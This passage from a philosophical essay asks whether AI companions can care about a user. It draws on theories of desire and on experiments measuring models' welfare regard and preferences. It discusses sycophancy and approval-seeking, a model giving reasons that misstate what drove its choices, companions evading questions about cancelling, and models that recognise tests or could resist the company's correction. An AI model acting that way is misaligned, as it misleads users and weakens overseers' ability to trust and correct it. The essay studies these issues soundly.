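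Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, argues that a language model can't be anyone's friend. In her view, friends must care about each other for the other's sake, and this care must dispose them to look after each other. She allows that a model can do some of the looking after, since its reassuring words may really comfort someone. But she thinks it doesn't care about that person, because it has no consciousness, no passions and no rich set of values. She also thinks that no one can care about the model for its own sake, because it has no interests of its own. It is like a swimming pool in this respect, since a pool's good condition benefits the swimmers and not the pool.

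Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, also argue that people can't be friends with an AI because it has no good of its own. But they point out that friendship, unlike simple benevolence, is mutual. A person can seek another's good while the other is indifferent to her or doesn't know she exists. So even if Idris can do nothing for the companion's sake, the companion might still be benevolent toward him. Only Helton's claim about what the model lacks bears on whether it is.

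Helton supports the claim mainly by observing that few theorists seriously attribute such states to current models. When a reader asked why a model couldn't have desires, she compared it with the human visual system, which learns and weighs information in complex ways without wanting anything. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity is enough for desire, but a weaker one to someone who points to a system that pursues a goal over several days and changes its plans when they fail, which the visual system doesn't do. Helton also holds that desires require feelings such as pleasure and pain. If she is right, a system without such feelings has no desires, however much it plans.

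### Wanting without feeling

Darwall would probably agree with her about care, because a companion with no feelings could not be sad for Idris as Tom could be for Nora. But benevolence is a matter of wanting, and it is less obvious that wanting requires feeling. A severely depressed father may feel nothing for weeks and still get up at night to check on his sick son. He wants the boy to be well, even if he feels no pleasure when he finds him well. A defender of Helton's view can answer that the father is still able to feel and that his desire somehow depends on this ability, which the example can't rule out.

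Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that most theories of desire don't mention feeling. They quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. One character in the simulated town had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into her plans. It would be hard to explain her conversations that day without saying that she wanted to hold a party, and on Stalnaker's theory that is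 enough for her to have had that desire.

Two of the theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss make it harder for an AI to count as having beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness would at most be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, wanting something is being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an unconscious system would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

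If the functional theories are right, a developer could apparently give Idris's companion a desire for his good by adding a sentence to its files: "You want Idris to flourish for his own sake." But the sentence might only lead the model to write what a caring character would write, as an actor plays a devoted son until the play ends. If the companion acted to promote Idris's good in every situation, including those no script had covered, the functional theories would leave little room to say that it was pretending. Since the words "for his own sake" would contribute nothing by themselves, the test is whether the system would go on promoting his good even when none of its other goals depended on it.

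Many companions only answer the last message and don't plan, so the case for them is weaker than for the character with the party. A companion that noticed on Monday that Idris was lonely, looked up the choir's rehearsal times and asked on Friday whether he had gone would be a better candidate.

The essay *Can you care without feeling?* more modestly proposes that care in a machine might consist in recognising what matters to someone, changing its behaviour after feedback and remembering earlier corrections. Its author was annoyed by a chatbot that kept apologising for the same mistake. These abilities are close to the readiness to respond to evidence about a person's good that benevolence seems to need. But Clara's adviser had that readiness too, for the sake of his fee. A reader of the essay adds that a good memory has to forget some things, such as what people preferred before they grew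 up.

### Aims that came from training

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, distinguish caring behaviour from caring about someone. A nurse may provide caring behaviour only because it is her job, but caring about a patient takes a stable disposition to meet his needs for his own sake. Her concern must be stable, but the definition doesn't require her to know much about him. They think AI systems can benefit users, sometimes with more patience than any human carer, without being intrinsically motivated to do so. One of their reasons is that the helpful behaviour depends on the choices of the people who program and sell the system.

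That dependence doesn't settle whether the aim is instrumental, because a programmer can have a further purpose without the system having it too. Clara's adviser could come to want her good for its own sake after years of working for a fee, and training could in principle produce an ultimate aim in a similar way.

It is much harder to know which aim training has produced. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 training cases, the reply that was good for the user was also the one the user liked. A system that aims at users' good and one that aims at their approval will then earn almost the same reward, and training will hardly distinguish them. The approval-seeking system might treat Idris's good as a means to his approval, or never represent his good at all. Either way, on most evenings it would tell him what a benevolent companion would.

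### The company behind the companion

When Idris subscribes, he also enters a relationship with the company that runs the companion. Earp and colleagues compare this with hiring a nanny. The parents pay the nanny, but they care about the child for the child's sake, and she may come to do so too. If she has to leave, the parents will try to make it easier for the child. The company has no such interest in Idris unless that is profitable. It benefits if he keeps using the app, and it can change the companion's manner, raise the price or close the service.

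When an update stopped Replika companions from responding to sexual advances, some users said the change had hurt them, and some believed it had hurt the companion too. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but nothing the companions had previously told their users could prevent it.

A maker's motives don't settle whether its companion is benevolent. A nurse in a profit-making hospital may care about her patients even if the shareholders only want money, and if a companion has aims, they needn't be its owner's. Conversely, when Idris's daughter sets an alarm to remind him to take his tablets, the benevolence is hers and not the alarm's. A company full of people who sincerely wanted to help the bereaved could likewise build a companion with no concern for anyone.

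Unlike the hospital, however, which can't rewrite the nurse's motives overnight, the company can retrain the companion or edit its instructions. Any concern the companion has for Idris will last only as long as the company allows. This can make its help less reliable, even if it doesn't make the concern less genuine today. People who run a model on their own computers avoid part of this problem because nobody else can update it, but they can still change it themselves. A lonely person might remove whatever made the companion disagree with him.

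Earp and colleagues see a dilemma for companies that sell such companions. If the app keeps reminding Idris of the commercial arrangement, he may be disappointed that his companion doesn't really care. If it doesn't, he may trust it with things he would otherwise keep to himself. Disappointment seems the smaller harm, at least for someone deciding how much to confide.

### How AI models treat each other

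Researchers have begun to test whether language models behave as if they cared about anyone's welfare, though mostly not their users'. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat other models. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for the other's own sake. They put five models into seven work situations. In one, a model manages another model that receives abusive comments on its code, and the manager can comfort it or report the reviewer. In another, a model can give up its place in a queue for computing time so a colleague can finish a job. In a third, a user asks the model to design an experiment that could be unpleasant for the model being studied, if that model can find anything unpleasant.

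Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard 38 per cent of the time on average, and the other four models did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time. The ranking varied widely between situations. Grok 4.3 almost never offered comfort but was the most likely to give up its place in the queue. The study came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, so independent replication would be useful.

Further tests on Claude Opus 4.8 showed what its behaviour depended on.

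| What the researchers varied | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| How distressed a struggling peer sounded | kept to its own task when distress was absent or moderate, and nearly always helped when it was high |
| How much other work it would leave undone by stepping into a hostile exchange | always stepped in when the cost was very low, and did so less often as it rose |
| The name on a peer that needed resources | shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, and 15% of the time with Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 |
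| The size of the model in an experiment | voiced more concern for larger models (rank correlation 0.86) |

We would expect the first two results from concern. The third looks more like loyalty to a name, because the label affected Claude's choice and the model behind it didn't. Yet people also do more for their relatives than for strangers in equal need, and we don't conclude that they don't care about their relatives. It is more troubling that Claude's stated reasons were a poor guide to what had affected its choice. It seldom mentioned the label. When it shared with a peer called Claude, it usually said that this was efficient, and when it refused others, it usually said that it had to focus on its task.

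Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard. A model that comforts a colleague may be following human manners, or it may have a general aversion to text that sounds distressed. It may share resources because its developers trained it to be helpful, or because it treats all the models as parts of one team. The reasons it gives for its behavior may also not be the actual causes.

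The researchers also admit that they don't know what is good or bad for a language model. They assumed that roughly the same things are good for models as for people, such as kindness and a way out of unpleasant situations. The models in the study presumably didn't know either. If any of them was concerned for a colleague, it had little idea what was good for that colleague, and its comfort may have been as useless as the chess book.

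### Testing a system trained to sound caring

Kind words are weak evidence of concern when developers have trained a system to produce them. Suppose Idris thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his companion has genuine concern for him. If it would say something kind with probability 0.99 if it had that concern and 0.98 if it didn't, hearing this should raise his estimate only to about 10.1 per cent. Now suppose it urges him to go back to the choir, although he will then use the app less. If it would do this with probability 0.9 if it had that concern and 0.3 if it didn't, his estimate should rise to about 25 per cent.

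Training for kindness may even make the useful evidence rarer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model turn them into criteria for grading replies. The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on such criteria, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on criteria for the opposite values. The difference was modest but in the same direction for all 20 values.

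A better test would compare what a system says with what it does when a choice requires giving something up. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, ran such a test on models' preferences about their own activities. They asked several Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model move between four virtual rooms. One room contained messages on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, dull tasks and criticism of the model. Some of the choices carried costs or rewards. The models' choices generally matched what they had said, though more closely for some models than for others. In a second experiment, rewording a questionnaire without changing its meaning altered the models' answers.

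The same method could test concern for a user. Researchers would look for cases in which what is good for Idris differs from what would serve each of the system's other possible goals. If its goal is approval, it should be reluctant to tell him something unwelcome, but less so when it has reason to believe that nobody will rate the reply. If its goal is to keep him using the app, it should become evasive when he asks how to cancel. If it only follows the company's instructions, it should drop the subject of the choir as soon as the company tells it to. Clara could likewise ask what her adviser would do if he no longer gained from helping her, but the question is easier to test on a machine, because researchers can run the same evening a thousand times and change one thing.

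Researchers can also test whether the companion responds to evidence about Idris's good. They could give it the note from March, let Idris mention the choir twice, and see whether it asks if he still wants to be alone. A system could pass this test without having any concern for him, as the adviser would. Repeated failure would suggest either that it had no concern or that its memory system hadn't passed on what he said, and the researchers would have to check which.

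The results would be informative only if developers hadn't trained the system on the same tests. If they had, a companion without concern for Idris might urge him to go to the choir as often as one with concern, and the 25 per cent would fall back to 10. A system might also recognise that it was being tested. The third comparison is risky because a companion that kept serving Idris against the company's instructions would be harder to correct if it were wrong about his good. Designers have a reason to prefer a companion that objects openly and then complies, although this makes it harder to tell its concern from its obedience.

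Looking inside the companion may provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says. Researchers would have such evidence if they found that it represented how Idris was faring, and that altering this representation changed its advice in the way we would expect from concern. Cassel and colleagues mention methods of this kind but didn't use them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept the result as good evidence that the companion wants Idris to do well, though Helton would still ask whether it feels anything.
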